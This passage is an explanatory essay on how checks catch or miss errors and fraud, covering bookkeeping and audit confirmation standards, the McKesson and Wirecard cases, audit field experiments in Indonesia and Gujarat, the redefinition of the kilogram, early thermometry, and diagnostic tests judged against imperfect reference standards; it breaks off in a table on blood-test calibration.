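
Most companies use double-entry bookkeeping, in which a clerk records every transaction as two equal amounts, a debit in one account and a credit in another. If a customer buys £8,000 of pumps on credit, the clerk debits the account for money that customers owe and credits the sales account. When the customer pays, the clerk debits the cash account and credits the account for money that customers owe. Total debits should always equal total credits.

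This catches many honest mistakes. If the clerk enters £8,000 on one side and £800 on the other, the totals differ by £7,200. But a manager who invents a sale of amount x adds x to both sides:

(debits + x) − (credits + x) = debits − credits

The false amount cancels, as a constant bias does when someone subtracts one reading from another. The manager can then also invent the customer's payment, which replaces an unpaid bill with cash that doesn't exist. The books still balance if the clerk never recorded a real sale, because both halves of the entry are missing.

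Auditors also compare each year's figures with the previous year's, but a long-running fraud can pass this test. In the invented example below (figures in £ millions), a manager adds £2 million of false sales every year and records them all as paid.

| Year | Real sales | Reported sales | Growth in reported sales | Cash that doesn't exist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0 | 12.0 | – | 2.0 |
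| 2 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 2.5% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 2.4% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 12.9 | 2.4% | 8.0 |

Real sales grew by just under 3% a year, so the reported growth looked normal. The comparison could have exposed the fraud only in the first year, when reported sales rose by an extra £2 million, and the manager might have attributed that to good trading.

The false cash, by contrast, accumulates. Someone who compares it only with last year's figure will probably see a successful company, but the bank's records would immediately show that £8 million is missing. Under double entry, a manager can still record a false sale but must also record a matching false amount in another account, often one that an outsider can check.

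### How auditors rank evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, ranks evidence by its source and how it reached the auditor. In general, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and an original document is more reliable than a copy or a scan. The company's own records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them, such as a rule that the person who sends out invoices can't also record payments. The international standard, ISA 500, ranks evidence similarly and adds that written evidence is more reliable than spoken evidence.

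The weakest evidence for the £8,000 sale of pumps is the sales manager's word, which the PCAOB does not accept as sufficient on its own. The invoice is a little better, but the company wrote it. The customer's signed order is better still because it came from outside, although the company has kept it in its files since. The best evidence of the four is a reply that the customer sends straight to the auditor, because nobody at the company has handled it.

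According to the same standard, more evidence of one type can't make up for its poor quality. Twenty invoices from a dishonest clerk can all be false, just as twenty readings from a scale that is 2 kg out are all wrong by 2 kg.

Outside documents also become less reliable as evidence when they pass through the company. A bank statement comes from the bank, but a clerk can edit the electronic file before forwarding it. A new paragraph in the standard therefore requires auditors to find out the source of such a file and how the company handled it. They must then test the file for changes or test the company's controls over it. The requirement applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). Auditors don't have to be experts in detecting forgeries, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document is not authentic.

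Under the same standard, if evidence from one source conflicts with evidence from another, the auditor should do whatever work will resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Perkin-Elmer had no rule of this kind when its instruments disagreed about Hubble's mirror.

### The checks on one sale

Suppose a company's ledger shows that it sold 40 pumps to a builders' merchant on 12 March for £8,000. An auditor can test this entry in several ways, and each can miss errors that another would find.

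In vouching, the auditor picks an entry in the ledger and looks for the documents behind it. For the £8,000 sale, the auditor asks for the customer's order, the delivery note and the invoice. If the company can't produce them, the sale may not have happened. Vouching can detect sales that are in the books but shouldn't be. It can't reveal a sale that is missing from the books, because the auditor can only pick entries that someone made.

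Tracing goes the other way, with the auditor picking a delivery note from the warehouse and looking for the matching sale in the ledger. If 40 pumps left the building and the ledger shows no sale, someone may have kept the money, or the company may be hiding income from the tax authorities. Companies usually number their delivery notes in sequence, so the auditor can also look for gaps. But tracing won't expose an invented sale with no delivery note, since the auditor starts from the delivery notes. The PCAOB treats the claim that recorded transactions occurred and the claim that the record is complete as separate claims that managers make when they present accounts.

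The auditor also compares the documents with one another. If the customer ordered 40 pumps, signed for 35 and received an invoice for 40, the company has overstated the sale by £1,000. Comparing dates can show that a company recorded a sale in December but delivered the goods on 2 January, which puts the income in the wrong year. This matching is good at catching mistakes, because the sales office, the warehouse and the accounts department are unlikely to make the same one, but it is much less able to catch deception by a manager who can write all three documents. PIP's staff similarly wrote the records they showed to the auditors who never tested its implants.

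Confirmation takes the question outside the company. The auditor writes to the builders' merchant and asks how much it owes. There are several ways to ask, and they produce evidence of different quality:

- A positive request asks the customer to reply in every case. It may state the balance and ask whether the customer agrees, or leave a blank for the customer to fill in. A busy clerk may sign the first version without looking anything up. The blank version prevents this by withholding the expected answer, as organisers of laboratory tests do, although fewer customers may bother to reply.
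- A negative request asks the customer to reply only if the stated balance is wrong. Silence might mean that the customer agrees, but it might also mean that nobody opened the letter.

The auditor has to send the request and receive the reply without the company's help. Otherwise, a dishonest manager can intercept the letter or supply the address of an accomplice. Even an honest reply shows only that the customer accepts the debt, not that the customer can pay it. Customers also have more reason to object to a balance that is too high than to one that is too low.

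The last check is physical. The number of pumps in the warehouse should satisfy a simple equation:

closing stock = opening stock + pumps bought or made − pumps sold

If the company invented the sale, the 40 pumps are still on the shelf and a count will show 40 more than the records. Auditors therefore attend the company's stock count and recount some items themselves. They trace some items from the count sheets to the shelves and others from the shelves to the sheets. The PCAOB cautions that observation gives evidence only about the moment it takes place, and that people may work differently when watched.

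To make an invented sale pass every test, a manager would need a false order, a false delivery note, a customer willing to lie to the auditor and a way to remove 40 pumps. Each is possible, but doing all four requires more accomplices and gives the fraud more ways to fail.

### How many sales an auditor has to check

A company may make 50,000 sales a year, so auditors often check a random sample. Suppose 5% of the sales in the ledger are false. The chance that a randomly chosen sale is genuine is 0.95, and the chance that all of n sales are genuine is

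0.95ⁿ

If 5% of the sales are false, the probability of a clean sample is 5.1% for 58 sales and 4.8% for 59, and it is lower still if more than 5% are false. An auditor who checks 59 sales and finds nothing wrong can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the rate were 5% or more, fewer than one such sample in twenty would be clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%. If the auditor finds one false sale, the sample must grow to 93, with no further errors, to support the same conclusion.

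The calculation assumes that the check exposes every false sale in the sample. If it exposes only a share d of them, and p is the share of sales that are false, the chance of an apparently clean sample is

(1 − pd)ⁿ

The table gives the number of sales that the auditor must check, without finding an error, to reach 95% confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | Check exposes every false sale | Check exposes half | Check exposes none |
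| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | No number is enough |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | No number is enough |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | No number is enough |

If a forger supplies a perfect set of documents for every invented sale, d is zero for vouching. The auditor could vouch all 50,000 sales without detecting the fraud. Only a different kind of check, such as confirmation or a stock count, could expose it.

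The error rate also gives a £50 sale the same weight as a £500,000 one, so auditors often check every sale above a certain amount and sample the rest. They cannot use the results for the large sales to estimate the error rate among the small ones, because they did not choose the large ones at random.

### McKesson & Robbins and Wirecard

A 1912 textbook recommended confirmation for bank deposits and customers' debts, according to the document that introduced the PCAOB's current standard on the subject (PCAOB, 2023). Confirmation became compulsory in the United States only after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company.

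The company's president and his brothers had invented a trade in crude drugs and produced the paperwork for it, so the accounts included stock that did not exist and debts from customers who owed nothing. The auditors used other procedures but did not ask the customers about the debts, and they missed the fraud, which came to light in December 1938. The next year, the American Institute of Accountants adopted a rule that made it standard procedure for auditors to confirm debts by writing directly to customers and to attend the stock count. From 1942 until the early 1970s, auditors who had not confirmed customers' debts had to disclose this in their published report.

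The new checks had auditors look beyond the company's paperwork by asking customers to confirm what they owed and by checking the stock in the warehouse. The American confirmation requirement covered customers' debts but not cash, even though a reported cash balance can be just as false. Many large audit firms confirmed cash anyway, or recommended it.

In June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. Some of the money was supposedly at a bank in Singapore. The PCAOB cites a *Financial Times* report from that month about a potential failure by the auditor, EY, to confirm the balances directly with the bank. According to the report's headline, the lapse lasted three years. EY had reportedly relied instead on documents from Wirecard and from a trustee supposedly looking after the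 money.

Those documents appeared to come from outside Wirecard and may have looked as good as a bank's reply, but the auditor did not get them directly from the bank. If the accounts did not exist, a reply from the bank would probably have exposed the fraud years earlier.

A confirmation reply is useful only if the auditor evaluates it properly. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action against the auditors of a Mexican homebuilder that had committed a multibillion-dollar fraud. The auditors had sent confirmation requests about the company's cash and received replies, but had not evaluated the replies properly.

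### What AS 2310 requires

In 2023, the PCAOB replaced its 30-year-old rules on confirmation with *AS 2310*, which applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The new standard keeps the requirement to confirm customers' debts and adds one for cash held by banks and other third parties. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation* reports that most auditors were already confirming cash. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said it made no sense to require confirmation for customers' debts but not for cash.

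An auditor can meet either requirement without a letter by directly accessing information that a knowledgeable outsider maintains, such as an account on the bank's own system. If neither method is feasible for a customer's debt, the auditor must look for outside evidence indirectly, for example by checking whether the customer paid the bill after the end of the year.

Negative requests no longer count as sufficient evidence by themselves. The auditor must choose which items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. The PCAOB had found auditors at both large and small firms who let the company's staff send or receive confirmations, and others who did not consider checking where an electronic reply had come from.

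The standard also has to work when people distrust unexpected messages. Many banks tell their customers not to answer unsolicited questions about their accounts. This is sensible protection against fraud, but it also discourages replies to auditors. Many American banks answer auditors only through an electronic service that passes messages between them. The service makes it harder for a company to forge a reply, but the auditor depends on its security and has to assess it.

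### How often confirmation detects errors

Auditors seem to trust confirmation more than the research justifies. Caster, Elder and Janvrin (2008), in *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use*, note that practitioners often regard confirmation as one of the most persuasive forms of evidence, although researchers have found it has limited value for many of the claims in a company's accounts. Armitage, in *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, asked practising auditors how often they thought confirmations detected errors. Their estimates were 20 to 40 percentage points higher than the rates researchers had measured.

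A researcher can measure the detection rate by deliberately sending customers wrong balances and counting how many object. Older studies found different rates, but all found that customers miss some errors. The rate corresponds to d in the sampling formula, so an auditor who overestimates it will check too few accounts. Suppose an auditor believes that customers object to 80% of wrong balances when the true figure is 50%. The auditor would think 74 replies were enough to rule out a 5% error rate, but it would take 119.

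Nobody can estimate such a rate for fraud by sending out wrong balances, because a customer who is part of the fraud will confirm whatever the company wants. Evidence about fraud comes mainly from cases that regulators have uncovered. *Enforcement release evidence on the audit confirmation process* (Janvrin, Caster and Elder, 2010) describes cases in which auditors might have detected a fraud if they had confirmed more items, such as large cash balances or the terms of important transactions. In other cases, managers had asked the auditors not to confirm certain accounts, the auditors had not checked that replies were authentic, or customers or suppliers had colluded with the company. These cases show how confirmation fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because they leave out the frauds that confirmation exposed or prevented.

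Electronic systems have made clerical errors rare. Caster, Elder and Janvrin, in *An Exploration of Bank Confirmation Process Automation*, used records from the largest American confirmation service and found that fewer than 2% of electronic confirmations contained an error that required a new request. Auditors were almost five times as likely as bank employees to make these errors, usually by entering an invalid account number. The study did not measure how many false balances the confirmations exposed.

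### Road accounts and core samples in Indonesia

It is hard to tell how much an audit misses, because the true figures are usually unknown. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, got around this by studying the accounts for village roads, which he could dig up to check. His randomised experiment covered 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically around $8,800 for each village's projects.

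Each village had to submit accounts showing how it had spent every rupiah of its grant. The accounts therefore always balanced, and stolen money had to appear as spending on something else. A village might claim to have bought 100 truckloads of rock when it had bought 70.

To estimate what each road had really cost, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 cm square, at random places along it. They measured the thickness of the sand, rock and gravel layers in each hole, then multiplied by the road's length and width. Others on the team asked suppliers and recent buyers outside the village about local prices, and asked workers what the project had paid them.

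Even a road built honestly contains less material than the builders bought, since some sand blows away and some stays in the truck. Olken therefore built four 60-metre test roads and measured all the materials before construction. Engineers later dug into them using the same method as on the roads under study, so he could calculate the normal loss and allow for it. The test roads worked like a calibration weight because he knew what had gone into them.

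The experiment tested whether the threat of an audit would reduce theft. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. Before construction began, Olken told villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out the results at a public meeting.

| Difference between the accounts and the engineers' estimate | Usual 4% chance of an audit | Certain audit |
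| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on the road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Spending on the road and smaller works, such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Prices paid for the road | −1.8% | −1.6% |
| Quantities used in the road | 27.6% | 20.7% |

The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. This result is fairly secure for the road and smaller works together, but less so for the road alone, because one version of the analysis gave a reduction of only 4.8 points, which chance could explain. The percentages themselves also depend on estimates of normal loss from just four test roads. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, because an error in those estimates would affect both groups in much the same way.

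The last two rows show that the money went missing because villages inflated the quantities they reported, while the prices they reported were accurate. A reviewer who compared the receipts with market prices would have found nothing wrong. The engineers found the shortfall by examining what was physically under the surface.

The government's auditors visited the construction sites and read the records, but mostly reported faults in the paperwork. They had at least one finding in 90% of the villages. Typical findings were missing receipts and tenders that broke the rules, which might make an official uncomfortable but don't prove theft. Villages with better paperwork did have less money missing, so the auditors' scores were somewhat informative. Still, almost 20% of the spending remained unexplained in villages that knew an audit was coming.

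In villages that were certain to be audited, project officials gave more of the jobs to their own relatives. This may have been another way to profit from the road, one the auditors didn't examine, but officials may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

A good audit method is of little use if the auditor would lose money by reporting the truth. In most kinds of private auditing, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this conflict of interest matters in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

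Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to hire a private firm to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator can ban auditors who submit false reports. But a factory that disliked an honest report could hire someone else, and auditors competed on price. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

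The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose the auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report contained.
- Engineers from independent colleges visited without warning and repeated a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days later.
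- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not know about this check. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. The engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to pass but not so low as to look implausible, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

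Under the new system, the share of auditors' readings in that range fell to 39%, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when the engineers were, so some may have polluted less on the day of the audit. This could explain part of the gap under the old system, but not the difference between the systems, because factories under the new one also knew their audit dates and their auditors still reported many more violations.

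Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The same firm could therefore be honest at one factory and dishonest at another, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

Under the old system, the average reported reading was too low but stayed roughly constant throughout the two years, so a regulator that compared each year's reports with the previous year's would not have found the problem. Only the engineers' separate measurements revealed the bias.

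The factories seem to have responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new system, mainly because the worst polluters had improved. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few factories with extremely high readings account for part of the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap those readings.

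The experiment can't show which of the changes caused the results, because every factory under the new system got all of them. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply when the payments for accuracy began, but this is a comparison over time, not between randomly assigned groups. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Random checks do little if the factory can still dismiss a strict auditor, nor does a central fund help much if the factory can still choose a lenient one.

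They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Auditors of listed American companies, for example, have faced oversight from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board since Congress created it in 2002, whereas Gujarat's auditors had very little. But the companies still pay their auditors, as AI developers often pay their outside assessors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors at regular intervals, but the 2002 law did not require it. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and its auditors were still reporting dirty factories as clean.

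## When the reference standard is itself imperfect

In Gujarat, engineers remeasured the factories that auditors had reported on, so researchers could show that the auditors were reporting false readings. But the engineers' instruments might also have been wrong, and so might the standards used to calibrate them. If every reference needs a better one to check it, the chain either goes on for ever or ends in a reference that nobody has checked.

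The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a related problem: people can judge accuracy only by comparing imperfect measurements with one another, which may all share a bias. For 130 years, mass measurements were traced through a chain of comparisons to one metal cylinder.

### The kilogram

From 1889 until May 2019, the kilogram was the mass of the international prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps in a vault near Paris. If someone had shaved 10% off the cylinder, its mass would still have been exactly 1 kg by definition, and the mass of everything else, expressed in kilograms, would have risen by about 11%.

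Nobody could therefore express the prototype's own drift in kilograms. BIPM could only compare it with copies, including six official ones in the same vault. Over the century to about 1990, the copies became heavier relative to the prototype by tens of micrograms, perhaps 50. (A microgram is a billionth of a kilogram.) The weighings could not separate any mass the prototype had lost from any mass a copy had gained. They also could not have detected a loss that affected every cylinder equally, which was a real possibility because the cylinders had the same composition and similar storage.

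In 2014, BIPM cleaned the kilogram prototype and its official copies and weighed them again. According to *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015), the differences in mass between the prototype and its copies had changed by an average of only 1 microgram since the previous comparison, so the weighings did not confirm the earlier trend.

The campaign did find an error further down the calibration chain. BIPM rarely used the prototype, so it relied on working standards for routine calibrations. These had lost mass, which *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) attributes to wear. Because BIPM still used their old values, its working version of the kilogram was off by 35 micrograms by 2014. The values it assigned to the national prototypes it calibrated were too high by about 4 micrograms in 2003 and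 about 35 in 2013, according to *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes* from PTB, Germany's national metrology institute.

BIPM's *CCM.M-K4 Final Report* (July 2014) took the agreement among national laboratories' results as evidence that the world's mass measurements were uniform. They were fairly uniform, but the laboratories' calibrations came from the same worn standards. Their results averaged about 10 micrograms below BIPM's own, which may have been a faint sign of the error in those standards, since laboratories with older calibrations would have had less of it. The report did recommend more frequent calibration and more research into how mass standards age.

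The bathroom scale's error of 2 kg is almost 60 million times as large as an error of 35 micrograms, so the scale's owner has no reason to worry about the prototype. Even among national laboratories, the stated uncertainties for a 1 kg weight ranged from 28 to 1,850 micrograms, according to CIPM (2015), the committee that supervises BIPM, so only the most precise laboratories would have noticed the 35-microgram error. The sceptic is right that the chain ends in something unchecked, but for most purposes the remaining error is too small to affect a decision.

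Since 20 May 2019, the definition of the kilogram has fixed the Planck constant at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m²/s. Laboratories can apply this definition by two very different methods. One is to use a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that physicists can relate to the Planck constant. The other is to calculate the number of atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. In a trial before the change, BIPM compared results from three laboratories with Kibble balances and two with silicon spheres. The methods have few sources of error in common, so comparing them can reveal errors that comparing two platinum cylinders can't.

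Physicists used an imperfect standard, the prototype kilogram, to build a better one. They could choose the number for the Planck constant only by measuring it in terms of the old kilogram, and CIPM told them to correct those measurements for BIPM's 35-microgram error. With the new standard, they can now measure the prototype's mass and find it to be slightly more or less than 1 kg.

### How thermometers improved without a known true temperature

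In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how anyone found out that a thermometer was right when there were no trustworthy thermometers to compare it with. Thermometer makers can see the height of the mercury but not the temperature, so they need a rule to convert one to the other. But they can't test the rule without already knowing the temperature.

This was a practical problem because different liquids expand differently. The figures below, from NYU lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature*, are for three thermometers that all read 0 °C in freezing water and 100 °C in boiling water.

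| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. When the calculated value was 40 °C, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But he assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton disputed this, and neither could test the assumption without a thermometer they both trusted.

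In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He assumed only that an object has one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because the glass expands too, and different types of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0 °C. Air thermometers did much better. Two that contained air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C.

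Regnault's test can show that a type of thermometer is unreliable, but it can't show that one reads the true temperature. Two types might both pass and still disagree, and the test offers no way to choose between them. A thermometer that Regnault filled with a different gas read about 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer near 320 °C, so the choice of gas mattered. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that Chang does not claim Regnault found a final proof. Scientists still had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

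Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer, to correct for the small amount of air in its thin tubes. This was reasonable because the correction was small and mercury was reliable enough at those temperatures. Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. Researchers start with a method they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. He compares it to looking at his scratched glasses through those same glasses and still seeing the scratches.

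In one of Chang's examples, Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids but found that the vessel warmed or cooled it. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the liquids, measuring the mixture, then repeating the experiment with the vessel at the measured temperature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mixture alone would settle at 40 °C and that the vessel's starting temperature counts for a fifth of the result. A vessel that starts at 50 °C gives 42 °C. Starting at 42 °C gives 40.4 °C, and starting at 40.4 °C gives 40.08 °C.

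Repeating the procedure shrinks the vessel's error each round until it is gone, but does not change a constant error in the thermometer. Convergence is therefore good evidence only about errors that the procedure can change.

Chang's history shows that people can improve a standard without a perfect starting point, but the improvement came from comparisons that a standard could fail. Varying the glass in mercury thermometers exposed the weakness of mercury. When the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, his critics proposed several other methods. Chang argues that each was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another (NYU). This agreement was better evidence than agreement among several sets of Wedgwood's clay would have been, because one rival method relied on the expansion of air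 and another on how long an object took to cool.

### When the test helps to choose the reference diagnosis

In medicine, the best available reference is often much less reliable than a reference weight. To evaluate a new test for a disease, researchers compare its results with reference diagnoses. They report its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. Both figures are correct only if the reference diagnoses are correct.

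The reference may also depend on the test. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* gives the example of a study that tests whether a hand X-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. The reference is whether the patient had surgery, but the surgeons looked at the X-ray when they decided. The X-ray will therefore seem to predict their decisions well even if it is a poor guide to who needs surgery. This is called incorporation bias. The paper finds it in three studies of how police officers identify drug impairment, where the same roadside sobriety test was both the test under study and part of the reference.

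Incorporation bias is common because many diagnoses depend on a doctor's judgement, and doctors use whatever results they have. It can also distort a comparison between two tests. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the older comparison test was also part of the reference diagnosis, which gave the older test an advantage.

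Researchers often score AI systems that read dental X-rays against experts who have looked at the same X-rays. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* argues that this can show whether a system finds the same dark areas as an expert, but not whether it detects disease at the root of the tooth. If the disease doesn't show on the X-ray, the system and the expert will both miss it, and their agreement will count as a success. A three-dimensional scan is a more independent reference, but it also misses about 10% of the cases that examining the tissue would reveal.

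### Independent and shared errors

A faulty reference can make a test look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the test and the reference make mistakes on the same cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* illustrates this with a constructed example. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have typhoid. The reference gives no false positives but detects only 100 of the 200 cases. A new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%.

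If the two make mistakes independently, the new test finds 80 of the 100 people whom the reference found, so its estimated sensitivity is correct. But it also finds 80 of the 100 whom the reference missed, and the researchers count these as false alarms. Together with 80 real false alarms among the 800 healthy people, this makes 160 out of 900, and the estimated specificity falls to 82.2%. (Mistakes in an AI benchmark's answer key can similarly turn a model's correct answers into errors.)

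Suppose that both tests tend to miss the same patients, perhaps because those patients have few bacteria in their blood. With a correlation of 0.4, the new test finds 96 of the 100 patients the reference found but only 64 of the 100 it missed. Its true sensitivity is still 80%, but the estimate against the reference is 96%.

Researchers sometimes try to improve the reference by combining tests. The composite reference in the table counts a person as infected if either the original reference or another imperfect test is positive.

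| How researchers judge the new test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against the truth | 80% | 90% |
| Against the reference, independent errors | 80% | 82.2% |
| Against the reference, shared misses | 96% | 84.0% |
| Against the composite, independent errors | 52.5% | 85.2% |
| Against the composite, shared misses | 53.2% | 85.4% |

The composite makes the sensitivity estimates much steadier, since the shared misses now change them by less than one percentage point. But the estimates are far too low, because the composite counts the additional test's false positives as infections.

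Statisticians have methods for correcting estimates of a test's accuracy if they know how often the reference is wrong. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several of these methods in simulations, and all performed poorly when the test and the reference shared errors. The methods assume independent errors, so knowing the reference's error rate is not enough to correct the estimates.

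The same problem affects people who check one another's judgements. Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82% of cases. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100%. More generally, if each is wrong with probability e and both are wrong together with probability q, they agree with probability

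1 − 2e + 2q

so more shared errors mean more agreement. The last column below gives the error rate that someone would calculate from the agreement by assuming that the errors are independent.

| Cases both raters get wrong | Agreement | True error rate of each rater | Calculated error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |

The raters are equally inaccurate in every row. A manager who chose the pair with the highest agreement would choose the one whose second rater adds no information. The same can happen with a panel of AI models that grade answers.

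### Estimating error rates without a reference

If two tests make independent errors, researchers can estimate how accurate both are without knowing who has the disease. Hui and Walter introduced the best-known method for doing this, which veterinary researchers often use. It is a form of latent class analysis, in which researchers infer the hidden (latent) true state of each case from the pattern of results.

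Suppose a vet uses two tests on 1,000 cattle in each of two herds. The invented results are:

| Result | Herd 1 | Herd 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both tests positive | 434 | 148 |
| Only test 1 positive | 126 | 72 |
| Only test 2 positive | 86 | 92 |
| Both tests negative | 354 | 688 |

The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of infected animals in each herd. Each herd gives three independent frequencies, because the fourth follows from the total. The vet therefore has six equations for six unknowns. One herd would give only three equations for five unknowns.

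*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the equation for the share of animals that are positive on both tests:

P(both positive) = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and p is the share of the herd that has the disease. The first part covers infected animals that both tests detect, and the second covers healthy animals that both wrongly identify as infected. The other equations have the same form.

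For the invented herds, the solution is that 60% of herd 1 and 20% of herd 2 have the disease. Test 1 has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and test 2 has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In herd 1, for example, 432 infected animals (0.9 × 0.8 × 600) and 2 healthy ones (0.05 × 0.1 × 400) are positive on both tests, which adds up to the observed 434.

The same equations also have a mirror-image solution that swaps infected and healthy animals and gives test 1 a sensitivity of only 5%. The counts fit both solutions equally well. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* says that researchers can usually reject the wrong one because it is implausible, but that still requires some outside knowledge of the tests.

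The method also requires the herds to have different rates of disease, since otherwise the second herd adds no information. Each test must work equally well in both herds. Most importantly, the tests must err independently once the animal's true state is known. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that, under this condition, if a vet already knew whether an animal was infected, one test's result would not help to predict the other's.

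The requirement that two tests make errors independently is hard to meet when the tests work in similar ways. If both look for antibodies, both may miss an animal that caught the disease last week and hasn't made any yet.

Suppose the two tests make exactly the same errors, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In herd 1, both are positive for 520 animals and negative for 480, and in herd 2, both are positive for 240 and negative for 760. The Hui–Walter equations then imply that both tests are perfect and that 52% of herd 1 and 24% of herd 2 are infected, when the true figures are 60% and 20%. This solution fits the counts exactly, so the vet could not detect the error from them.

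Researchers can add terms for errors the tests share, as *Comparative analysis of tuberculin and defined antigen skin tests* did for tuberculosis in buffaloes. In the two-herd example, this adds two unknowns, one for infected animals and one for healthy ones, but no equations. A third herd would bring the system to nine equations and nine unknowns, but many solutions would still fit the counts. The vet would need different kinds of tests or outside information, such as examining some animals after death.

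### A blood test with no reference procedure

Laboratories sometimes need a common standard for something that nobody can measure reliably. One example is soluble transferrin receptor, a blood protein that increases when a person lacks iron. It is useful because infections don't affect it much, whereas they can raise ferritin, the more common measure of iron stores. But it has no reference procedure, and manufacturers' tests for it give very different results.

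Lyle, Budd and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability*, compared six testing procedures on blood serum from 20 donors. They had to create their own target value, so they averaged the results of three of the procedures. They chose the three whose readings of a World Health Organization (WHO) reference material were within about 20% of its stated value. The other three gave readings that were much further away.

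The table shows each procedure's median difference from the target, first with the manufacturer's calibration, then after laboratories recalibrated with the WHO material. The last column shows the difference when the researchers instead used three pools of human serum to adjust the original results mathematically.

| Procedure | Original | WHO material | Human serum pools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
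| Roche, test I | +151.4% | −28.2% | +0.8% |
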